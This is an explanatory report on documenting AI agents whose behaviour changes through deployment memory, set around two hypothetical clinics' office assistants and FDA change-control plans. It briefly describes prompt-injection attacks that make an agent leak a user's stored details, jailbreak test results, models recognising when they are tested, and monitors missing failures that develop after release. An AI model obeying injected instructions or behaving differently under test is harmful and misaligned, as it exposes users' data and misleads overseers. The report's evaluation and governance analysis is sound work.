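# Documentation standards for AI agents whose behavior depends on their deployment history

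## What changes in an agent after release, and which documents describe it

An AI agent is a model together with the tools, instructions, permissions and stored information that let it act, such as by reading an inbox, booking an appointment or filing an insurance claim. Developers test an agent before release and publish the results in documents such as model cards and system cards. Many agents now keep information from one task to the next, so their behavior can change through use even when nobody releases a new version. A documentation standard for such agents must specify what to record about them after release, how often to record it, and who should be able to read it.

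Two hypothetical clinics, Elm Clinic and Quay Clinic, buy the same office assistant from the same vendor on the same day in March. Each receives a deployed copy, meaning one agent in use by one customer, including whatever it accumulates there. On the first morning the two copies are identical. They run the same model under the same instructions, and both can read the clinic's calendar, answer patients' messages and draft insurance claims. The vendor has published a test result showing that the assistant refuses to give appointment details to anyone but the patient.

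Elm treats many elderly people whose children manage their appointments. Its receptionists kept overruling the assistant when it turned these relatives away, and after some weeks the assistant saved a note that relatives who know the patient's date of birth may be told appointment times. Quay had a complaint about a misdirected email in its second week, so its manager told the assistant to check with her before writing to anyone outside the clinic. The assistant saved that instruction. It also worked out a procedure for one insurer's awkward forms, and the manager was pleased with the results and now lets it submit those claims without review.

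In September, both clinics receive the same message from a man who asks when his mother's next appointment is and gives her date of birth. Elm's copy replies with the day and hour, while Quay's forwards the message to the manager. The vendor has changed nothing since March, and its test result is still on its website.

A copy's state is what it carries forward from earlier use: memories, notes, saved procedures (which developers call skills), permissions and open tasks. In some designs, the state also includes altered weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets. A copy's deployment history is the sequence of inputs, outputs and updates that produced its state. Elm's copy and Quay's copy come from the same release but have different deployment histories.

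### Four levels of learning

An agent's history can change its behavior through different mechanisms, and the effects are stored in different places. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI systems by where those effects end up. It defines continual learning as adaptation that happens automatically during use. This excludes new versions from the developer and fine-tuning (extra training) that a user starts on purpose, because somebody decides on each of those changes.

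| Level | What use changes | How long the change lasts | At the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | The assistant treats every message as if it were the first |
| In-context | The context window, the text a model reads before it answers | Until the session ends | A receptionist's correction holds for the rest of that conversation |
| Storage-based | A store outside the model, which the agent writes to and reads later | Across sessions | Elm's note on relatives, Quay's procedure for the insurer's forms |
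| Parameter-based | The weights, or other internal settings of the system | Across sessions | The receptionists' corrections retrain Elm's model, and no note exists for anyone to read |

One product can learn at several levels. The clinics' assistant learns in context during a conversation and through its store between conversations. Storage-based and parameter-based learning can also be separate for each user or shared across all users. If the vendor had pooled the lessons from both clinics, the two copies would still match in September, but both would differ from the agent the vendor tested.

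Pacchiardi and colleagues fit all four levels into one formula. A language model has no single fixed answer to an input. It draws an answer at random from a range of possible ones, some much likelier than others. Call the input x, the output y and the state z. The output is a draw from

p(y | z, x)

which is the probability of each possible output, given the state and the input. After every turn an update mechanism computes the next state from the current state, the input, the output and any feedback r from the surroundings, such as a receptionist's correction. Written as a function U:

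next z = U(z, x, y, r)

In a frozen system, U returns the old state unchanged, so the state remains z₀, its value at release, no matter how many times U is applied. Every output is drawn from p(y | z₀, x), where only x can vary. If Elm and Quay had bought a frozen assistant, both copies would be in the same state even though their histories differed by thousands of messages. The man asking about his mother would have the same chance of a refusal at either clinic, though the wording might differ because each reply is a random draw. If a tester had measured that chance in February, the result would still hold in September.

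With in-context learning, U adds each turn to the state, and the state resets to z₀ when the session ends, so history affects behavior only within a conversation. Testers can partly account for this by running long conversations as well as single questions, because every real session starts from z₀, as their tests do.

Nothing resets a store, so by September Elm's copy is in state z_E and Quay's is in state z_Q, and p(y | z_E, x) need not equal p(y | z_Q, x) for the same message x. The February test measured p(y | z₀, x), but neither copy has been in state z₀ since the spring. The same is true of parameter-based learning, except that the weights are now among the parts of z that change.

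The formula doesn't specify how much the two distributions differ. A copy whose store holds only the opening hours of local pharmacies may refuse relatives exactly as often as it did at release. Experiments would have to measure how much real histories change behavior that matters for safety.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, shows that differences in memory alone can materially change the answer to an identical question. In one example, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes, and recommends one trigger by its product number. In another example, a user asks about takeaway food that is still available tonight. ChatGPT lists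 all-night places in Singapore when it relies on a stale memory of a trip, and restaurants near the user's home in California when its memory is up to date. OpenAI picked these examples to sell a feature, so they are weak evidence of how often memory changes an answer.

### The dispute over memory

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post by the researcher Fazl Barez, reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to a model's weights. Barez argues that when ChatGPT recalls a name or reads an uploaded file, it looks up information and the model itself does not change.

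Barez's reason is that somebody can delete a harmful document an assistant retrieves, but removing harmful patterns from the weights means altering the weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Barez compares deleting the document to fixing a reference and altering the weights to brain surgery. Learning in the weights could also overwrite the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because that training sits in the same weights with no barrier to protect it. Keeping what the model learns in a separate store leaves its safety training unchanged.

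Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory as learning because the distribution of a product's answers to the same question can change over time. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent memory, takes the same position and describes memory as what lets an agent adapt continually while its model's weights stay fixed.

Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Barez co-wrote the Pacchiardi paper, which recommends the Oxford post, and the two accounts yield the same probabilities. Barez draws the boundary of the system around the weights, so Elm's note is part of the input, and a fixed model receives the note and the man's question together. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw it around the whole assistant, so the note is part of the system's state. With the narrower boundary, testers could in principle have covered Elm's copy before release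 by trying the model with every note it might write, but nobody can list those notes in advance.

The wider boundary is more useful for documentation, because a patient whose appointment details go to a stranger isn't helped by learning that the weights never changed. A good record would still preserve the narrower boundary's distinction, since it affects what a clinic can repair. Elm's manager can open the note, read it and delete it.

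Deletion is also harder than the Oxford post's example suggests. Hu and colleagues describe memory as a cycle in which an agent forms candidate memories, combines them with its existing ones, and retrieves some of them when it acts. In the second step, the agent can merge entries, resolve conflicts between them and discard those that look useless. Once Elm's note has been merged into a broader summary of how the clinic treats families, deleting the original line may not remove its effect. If the old conversations remain, the agent could also recreate the note from them later. A manager can check only memory held as text, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from memory held in the weights and from latent memory, which consists of the model's internal numerical representations.

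Document retrieval is hard to classify. Pacchiardi and colleagues list it under storage-based learning, whose defining feature is a store that the system can write to, while Hu and colleagues separate static retrieval from agent memory. If only the vendor edits the library, the agent's state does not depend on how each clinic has used it. The vendor still has to record its own edits, but one record can cover all customers.

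### What is in use in late 2026

Every chat product that handles multi-turn conversations uses in-context learning. Storage-based learning is now in mass use too, in products such as ChatGPT, through its memory feature. OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, which ChatGPT wrote mostly in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past conversations and writes memories without being asked. In June 2026 it began to release a system that builds on this process and is designed for hundreds of millions of users and for memories that span several years. Paying users in the United States came first, with other countries and the free tier to follow. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, including people who don't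 have memory switched on.

The move from saved facts to dreaming matters for anyone who wants to reconstruct ChatGPT's state. In 2024 a user could more or less recall what they had asked ChatGPT to remember. Now an automated process selects and rewrites the material, and the user sees a summary they can correct. OpenAI judges how useful the result is by whether ChatGPT carries helpful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current.

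Agents that do office and programming work write to their own stores. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite skills, agents that edit files, and systems that repeatedly revise the text they work from as examples. Quay's procedure for the insurer's forms is one such skill.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents that continue working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects it to apps and sets what it may do alone, so its state includes permissions and unfinished work as well as memories. It uses the same memory whether the user reaches it by text message or in the app. The Japanese edition of the launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), promises that the longer a dot and its user work together, the more the dot will learn about the user's preferences,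 way of thinking and expected quality of work. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (2026) lists tasks such as scheduling meetings and budgeting, which are close to what a clinic would want from an office assistant.

At launch, OpenAI offered dots to eligible adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It gave enterprises a beta that was off by default. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) describes dots as a rival to Muse, an assistant from Meta.

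As far as outsiders can tell, parameter-based learning in general-purpose models is still at the research stage. Barez wrote in January 2026 that it had not arrived at scale in the leading models and was probably some way off, but also noted that developers disclose little about how often they update the models behind their products. Later that year, Pacchiardi and colleagues still classed weight changes after deployment as under research. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has cofounded a company called Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the company aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, which suggests that its founders regard the problem as unsolved.

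So the pressing documentation problem in late 2026 is the one at Elm and Quay, where an agent's weights stay fixed, its stores grow, and customers change its permissions as they come to trust it.

### Model cards, system cards and audit files

A customer or assessor who wants to know how an agent behaves can consult three main kinds of document. One is the model card, a short public document that describes a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. Its readers are mostly people choosing a model, such as programmers, buyers and researchers who want to compare models. The vendor's engineers would have read one before building the clinics' assistant.

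A system card is longer than a model card and covers more than the model. The developer reports on the tests, risks and safeguards of a released system, including testers' attempts to provoke harmful behavior and the filters or limits added in response. Safety researchers, journalists, officials and the more careful corporate customers read system cards. The vendor's claim about appointment details belongs in a system card.

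An audit file holds the test procedures, raw results, design decisions, change log and other records that an outside assessor needs to check the developer's claims. It is usually confidential, and its readers are auditors and regulators. If a system card reports that the assistant refuses requests from relatives, the audit file should contain enough detail for someone to repeat the test.

These documents serve different readers, but they all assume that the system in use is the one the developer tested. Barez illustrates this assumption with a government institute that examines models before release. The institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then deploys the model. The report is informative because the deployed model is the same as the tested one. Once the model learns during deployment, Barez writes, the evaluation has a "half-life" and the model card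 describes something that no longer exists.

Barez makes that argument only about weights, and by the Oxford post's reasoning a test of the clinics' assistant would remain valid until the vendor's next version. Pacchiardi and colleagues also apply it to stores and to monitoring after release. Developers calibrate their monitors, the programs that watch a deployed system for bad outputs, on the released version, so a monitor can miss failures that develop later. The 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* makes a similar point about training, that many current methods for aligning models assume a single static base model.

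The assumption fails for only some parts of a document. In September the vendor's account of the weights, including the training data and the model's size, is still accurate for both clinics, because both run the weights they received in March. The list of permissions describes the default setup, but Quay's manager has since allowed more than that. The result on appointment details applies to a copy with an empty store, which neither clinic has. If the assistant had learned by updating its weights, the account of the weights would be out of date too.

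Barez observes that a label like GPT-4-0613 works because everyone knows which model it refers to. Elm's copy and Quay's copy have the same version name, so the name doesn't distinguish them. A regulator who looked it up while investigating the disclosure at Elm would find a test in which the assistant refused.

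## The case for documenting each release

The vendor's published test is still useful to the regulator investigating the disclosure at Elm Clinic. She can ask the vendor for a fresh copy of the March release, send it the man's message a few hundred times, and count how often it reveals the appointment. If it almost never does, something that changed at Elm is the cause, and she knows to look in the store of Elm's copy. Without a fixed release, she couldn't tell a fault the vendor shipped from one that developed at the clinic.

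The case for release documents starts from that baseline. A release does not change, so outsiders can repeat its tests and compare the results with those of other releases. A single company issued it and can be held accountable for it. One document also serves every customer and contains no users' messages, whereas a record of Elm's copy would contain many patients' names. OpenAI can publish one system card for a model that a billion people use, but publishing a separate card for each user's copy would be impractical.

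### From model cards to agent cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish more than a single average score, because an average can hide a model's poor performance for some groups of people. Their card has fields for the developer, date, version, intended uses, and test results broken down by group. They filled in cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity. Both models are frozen, so their cards stay accurate however long people use them.

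System cards extended documentation from the model to the product. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how outside experts had tested an early version for dangerous answers, how the launch version compared with it, and which usage policies and monitoring applied to the model.

Agents needed further tests because they take actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that browses websites, runs code and reads files from a user's connected accounts. OpenAI measured how often the agent asked the user before actions that required confirmation. The rate was 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. It also measured how well the agent ignored malicious instructions planted in web pages. The card also describes a "watch mode", which pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive while it is working somewhere sensitive, such as an email account.

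The documents now cover filters, tools and permissions as well as the model, and memory could be added next. No established format does this for agents yet. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, list about a dozen ways of documenting AI systems, including datasheets, safety cases and reward reports. Reward reports are meant to follow a learning system as it changes. Apart from the cards in their own index and its predecessor, they know of no comparable framework for agents.

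### What a fixed release makes possible

The ChatGPT agent card compares the new agent with Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, on some of the same tests. The new agent was better than the latest Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages (95% of cases against 89%). It was worse at resisting attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive information and send it out (67% against 75%), and it refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers (89% against 98%). A company about to switch from Operator could see from these results what it would lose. Nobody could make such a comparison between two copies that had each spent six months with a different customer, because the customers' influence would be mixed in with the developer's.

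Comparisons also depend on the settings. When OpenAI tested factual accuracy, it compared the agent with a version of its o3 model that could browse the web. That version scored better than o3 did in its own card, where the model was tested without browsing. OpenAI could match the settings because o3 was still available to test either way.

Documenting each release also helps developers correct mistakes, because new scores can replace old ones only if both describe the same model. OpenAI dated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) September 3, and on September 22 it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) identifies two versions of ChatGPT's default model by date. It uses the August 15 version as the baseline for the October 3 update, which it credits with cutting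 unsatisfactory replies in conversations about mental distress by 65–80%.

Releases also give a developer a chance to stop before deployment. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before it launched its dots agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). For GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had worsened, and it adjusted the models' refusals in response. Elm's note, by contrast, took effect without anyone deciding that it should.

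Tests of a fixed model can still give misleading results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it is in a test. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time. This problem affects all documentation that relies on tests, and keeping records of each copy wouldn't solve it.

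Several companies may share responsibility for an agent, which complicates the argument for documenting releases. The vendor can answer for the state z₀ in which it shipped the clinics' assistant, but it may have bought the model from another company. Most agents combine one firm's tools and instructions with another's model, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page concludes that no single entity bears clear responsibility for the result. Customers also shape the agents they use. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built with HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform, as joint products of the platform and the customer, neither of which can see everything the other contributed. A release document can still state which company supplied which part on the day of release, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

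### ChatGPT agent and its disabled memory

A developer can also keep its release documents accurate by limiting what an agent accumulates. For example, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, it turned off ChatGPT's existing memory feature for the agent.

OpenAI turned off memory to leave less for an attacker to steal through prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. The instructions could tell the agent to copy the user's private details from its memory and send them to the attacker. In OpenAI's hardest test of this kind, the model failed to resist about a third of the attacks when it relied on its training alone, without the product's monitors and confirmations.

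Disabling memory also helped keep OpenAI's tests valid, although OpenAI did not give that as a reason. Nothing carried over between conversations, so tests with several rounds of messages in one conversation were the right length.

This was less convenient for users. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* includes a list of complaints in which an early user put the lack of memory and of some connections to other services second, after slowness.

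OpenAI wrote in the card that it might revisit the decision, but the public record of what followed is confusing. The company's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), cover the July launch and an August extension to business and education customers, and neither entry mentions memory. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page, which describes the product as of the end of 2025, lists two conflicting details. The memory architecture entry is that the agent can use the chat history and a store of memories, while the safety measures entry is that memory is disabled at launch. Both would be correct if OpenAI had switched memory on after launch, but the first may simply describe ChatGPT as a whole, so the page doesn't establish whether or when OpenAI reversed its decision for this agent.

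Fourteen months after launching an agent without memory, the company launched dots, which carry memories and unfinished work from one conversation to the next. A developer can withhold memory for a while, but an assistant is hard to sell if users have to keep repeating everything to it and a competing one remembers.

Switching on memory changes which tests apply, so a developer could clear up the confusion by treating it as a release, with a date, a new entry in the card and new test results. Readers of the ChatGPT agent card would then know whether its results still described the product.

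### What current system cards record

Leading developers already revise their cards. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) on April 7 and listed corrections the next day. One correction removed a quotation that Anthropic had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) is dated June 9. Two days later, Anthropic corrected figure labels and the setting at which the model had done best on one test. The changelog also lists a revised description of a safeguard.

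OpenAI also keeps change logs, and it extends old cards to cover new models. On September 22 it added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card for two related models, Sol and Luna, and on October 7 it issued a separate update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). On October 26 it documented another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, opens with a link to a change log. A card can also show that a product has been withdrawn. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini now has a notice at the top that the system is no longer in production.

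Developers can use the document for each release to record what they learned after the previous one. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic refers to its August 2026 risk report and to its increased uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

These revisions correct the document, add a model, or update the developer's view of a risk. None of the entries described here concerns what an agent has accumulated while working with a customer.

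Memory is harder to find in the cards. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini lists it among the models' tools, next to web browsing and file search. The first nine sections of the GPT-6 Astra card have headings for jailbreaks over several turns, prompt injection, simulated users in mental distress and behavior in realistic workplaces, but none for memory. A test under one of those headings could still have run with memory on. A buyer would have to check each test to find out, but OpenAI could settle the question with one line at the front of the card. It already includes a similar line in the GPT-5.5 card, stating that the results come from offline evaluations, run outside the live product, except where noted.

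Such a line would matter most for dots. OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for them. At launch it published a post on its website, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which describes each dot's separate workspace, how sign-ins work and which checks run before a dot acts. TechSpot reports that dots run on GPT-6 Astra, so that model's card covers part of what a customer gets. The card is dated 26 days before dots went on sale, when no customer's dot had any history to test.

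### How many agents have a release document

The examples so far come from companies that publish a good deal. Staufer and colleagues looked at the wider market by choosing 30 widely used agents and filling in 45 fields for each, as of December 31, 2025. They used public sources and asked the companies for corrections. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One case study in the paper counts two, but the main findings name all four.) For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information on third-party testing.

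Sources differ on how many of the 1,350 fields were empty. The University of Cambridge's February press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), gives 198. The conference version of the paper and the AI Agent Index website give the current figure, 227. Browser agents had the largest share of empty safety fields in the press release, at 64%, but in the paper enterprise agents do, at 66%, with browser agents at 60%. The clinics' assistant would count as an enterprise agent, so its real counterparts are now in the group with the least safety disclosure.

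An empty field means that the researchers found nothing public. A vendor may have test results that it shows to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves. They also counted only documents about the agent, so a thorough card for the underlying model did not count. That rule makes sense for the clinics, because a card for the model inside their assistant would not cover the assistant's calendar access or note-saving.

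The Index gives advocates of release documents a good argument for requiring those documents first. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found, in the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, ample information on what agents can do and little on their safety. If most developers still don't describe the agent they ship, a regulator who demanded a record of every deployed copy would have no baseline to compare it with. The Index can't show, though, that better release documents would be enough.

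### What a card could include about memory

A card can describe how an agent's memory works without describing what the memory contains. The fields below would apply to every copy of a release, and the vendor would revise them only when it changed the design. The last column gives possible answers for the clinics' assistant.

| Field | What the vendor would state | The clinics' assistant |
|---|---|---|
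| Contents | What the agent keeps between sessions, and whether people can read it | Notes, skills, permissions and open tasks, all readable |
| Triggers | What causes the agent to save something | An instruction from staff, or repeated corrections |
| Sources | Whose words can end up in memory | Staff only; a patient's message cannot create a note |
| Reach | Which of the vendor's rules a saved entry can loosen | The rule on appointment details, among others |
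| Deletion | Whether deleting an entry also removes summaries made from it | No |
| Permissions | The default, and the most a customer can allow | Staff review every claim; a manager can remove the review |
| Test state | Whether memory was off, empty or filled in each test, and over how many sessions | On, with an empty store; one session |

With this table, Elm's manager could have learned in March that her receptionists' corrections might weaken the rule on appointment details. She could have asked the vendor to lock that rule or chosen another product. The regulator could also learn from the table that a saved note could have caused the disclosure and that copies at other clinics might have the same problem.

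For the row on test state, a vendor could also prepare several sample memory stores, such as one from an imaginary clinic with lenient staff and one from a strict clinic, and publish the refusal rate for each. Developers already test more than one setting when they expect the difference to matter. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI explains that it evaluated the Pro version separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks. Memory is at least as likely to affect the risks of an agent that handles patients' appointments. But the samples would cover only the kinds of clinic that the vendor thought of, and a vendor might not anticipate a note like Elm's, which came from an ordinary annoyance at the front desk.

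Vendors can go further by enforcing the important rules outside the agent, where its memory can't change them. Suppose a separate program inspected every outgoing message and blocked appointment details unless the recipient was the patient. The man would then get no answer, whatever notes Elm's copy had saved. If the program kept no state of its own, a test of it before release would stay valid. OpenAI's post on dots describes a separate check before a dot acts, along with "Custom Rules" in which users set their preferences. If such a check takes the customer's own rules into account, its decisions will vary from one copy to the next, and the developer will again have to describe a range of behavior.

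Good release documents are therefore enough for behavior that the vendor fixes. They are also the cheapest way to document it, but most vendors haven't yet written them. They cannot establish what happened at Elm, because the regulator needs to know whether the note was in the store on the day of the message, who had seen it, and what it was based on. Locking every rule would avoid the question, but it would remove much of what customers pay for. Elm's staff wanted an assistant that would deal with patients' children, and Quay's manager valued the procedure for the insurer's forms, which did not exist when the vendor shipped the product.

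## The case for approving changes in advance: US medical device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, lets makers of AI-based devices seek advance approval for changes they want to make after release. The maker submits the device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that lists the changes and explains how the maker will test and release each one. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

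The clinics' assistant would not need FDA authorization, because US law excludes software for administrative work such as scheduling and billing from its definition of a medical device. But companies that make software for reading scans or monitoring patients have the same problem as the assistant's vendor, because they want to improve their products after release and the regulator's evidence dates from before it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as the most developed outside model for the EU's own provision on planned changes.

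### When a changed device needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. Low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate can use a route called De Novo.

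The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarizes when a change to a device requires a new submission. The maker of a 510(k)-cleared device must file a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for PMA devices, whose makers generally need a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. These rules also cover improvements, so a maker that retrains its model to give fewer false alarms may have to file even if every test shows that the new model is better.

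The maker reviews and approves smaller changes itself, then documents them in the device master record, its own file of the device's specifications. Makers of PMA devices also list these changes in periodic reports to the FDA. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would normally require only these steps.

These rules suit a product that seldom changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A model that learned from every patient could need repeated submissions, so makers mostly sold "locked" algorithms, which change after authorization only when the maker deliberately updates them. These correspond to the frozen systems in the classification by Pacchiardi and colleagues.

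*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which concerns similar rules in the EU, attributes makers' preference for static models to the paperwork and cost of a new assessment. It also describes how a static model gradually becomes less accurate, even though its software stays the same, as patient populations, clinical practice and measuring equipment change over the years. The rule that makes updates expensive therefore also discourages makers from correcting this decline.

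### From the 2019 proposal to the 2025 guidance

The FDA introduced the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in an April 2019 discussion paper. Congress made it law on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may attach conditions, including labeling, performance requirements for each change, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. The law covers devices with or without AI.

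In 2023 the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices. It also agreed on joint principles with Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, under which planned changes must be clearly defined and verifiable. The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024, and Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that it stayed close to the draft. The FDA widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general and replaced a recommendation for "real-world monitoring" with one for post-market surveillance plans. RAPS (2024), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, also noted a new section on version control.

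The FDA issued another final version of the guidance in August 2025, and it seems to have changed little of substance. The FDA's page for *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same purpose and contents of a plan and lists no changes. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarize a document with the same three-part plan, the same limits and the same penalties for departing from a plan. The flowchart and the six worked examples are on the same pages as in 2024. The December 2024 text is therefore still a good guide to how plans work, although a maker applying now would use the 2025 wording.

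Neither version of the guidance is binding. When the FDA writes "should", it is making a recommendation, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. An authorized plan, however, becomes part of the device's marketing authorization, and the maker has to follow it.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan's Description of Modifications lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the device should reach afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Under its separate 2024 draft for devices of all kinds, a plan should likewise contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated," as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*.

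Suitable changes include retraining on the same type of input to improve accuracy, making the device compatible with more equipment, and improving its performance for a particular group within the already authorized patient population. Every change must stay within the device's intended use and, with few exceptions, within its indications for use, which state more specifically which conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA considers most changes to the indications too hard to judge in advance.

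The Modification Protocol describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The FDA recommends that the maker address all four components of the protocol for every change on the list.

The data component covers where new data will come from and how the maker will use them. Developers divide data into a training set to fit the model, a tuning set to choose between candidate versions, and a test set to measure the chosen version's performance. They must keep the test set away from the people developing the model, because a model exposed to the test cases will score higher on them than on new cases. Reusing a test set causes a milder form of this problem, since developers learn a little about its contents from each round of results. The FDA therefore asks how the maker will limit this. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data, and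 should represent the device's intended patients. The maker must also specify the reference standard, which is the best available way to establish the right answer for each case, such as the combined judgment of several specialists.

For retraining, the maker states which parts of the software may change and which will stay fixed. It also states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, observed drift or a set date. The protocol should also describe how the maker will detect overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training cases and does worse on new ones.

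The performance evaluation sets out the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must reach. The maker chooses the criteria before it has a new version to test, so it can't loosen them after a disappointing result. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, and checks that functions it didn't intend to change still work. If a failure is "unresolvable", the maker records it and does not release the change. Baumhardt points out that this word was new in the final guidance. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

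The update procedure describes how a change will reach users and what the manufacturer will tell them about it, including any difference in performance. It also covers cybersecurity checks, revised labels, monitoring after release and, where applicable, the conditions for restoring the previous version. A table in the plan links each change to the methods that apply to it, so a reviewer can look up which tests support it.

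In the Impact Assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. For each change, the maker compares the unchanged device with a version that has only that change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose a plan for a skin-lesion program includes new phone cameras and retraining on more images. Either change might be harmless alone, but retraining on images from the old camera could make the program less accurate on the new phones.

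A maker with a plan still has to produce as much evidence as one without. One of the FDA's stated goals for the protocol is for the maker to generate the same information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its own records. The FDA reviews the method once, before any change, and can inspect the results later.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that analyzes signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes physiologically unstable. The maker wants fewer false alarms, and its plan allows it to retrain the model on more data if the new version doesn't miss too many real emergencies.

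The FDA writes the acceptance criterion with letters in place of numbers. The original device has a sensitivity of y%, meaning that it detects y of every 100 real episodes of instability. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity may fall below y by no more than a margin of z percentage points. A test on a limited number of patients can only estimate sensitivity, so the maker calculates a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the results. If we treat y as exactly known, the new version passes on sensitivity when

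lower end of the interval > y − z

If y is 90 and z is 2, the limit is 88%. A new version with an estimated sensitivity of 89.5% and an interval from 88.4% to 90.6% passes. With fewer test patients, the same estimate might have an interval from 87% to 92%, and the version would fail because its true sensitivity could plausibly be below 88%.

The margin applies to the original device, so a series of small losses can't add up to a large one unnoticed. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, the monitor could lose 1.5 points in every update and still pass, for a total loss of 6 points after four updates. Measured against the original, the second update would already fail, because the monitor would be 3 points below its starting level.

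In the FDA's successful scenario, the maker collects data as planned, retrains the model and meets both criteria. It then updates the labels, informs users and documents the change, but doesn't need a new submission.

In the other scenario, the maker retrains the model to improve sensitivity and finds that neither sensitivity nor the false alarm rate has changed. However, the new model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not. The maker wants to advertise this ability and add it to the indications for use. It followed its plan in retraining the model, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker must file a new submission.

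The monitor's maker noticed the new ability during testing and could decide what to do before any hospital relied on it. But Quay's copy developed its procedure for the insurer's forms when it was already working in the clinic.

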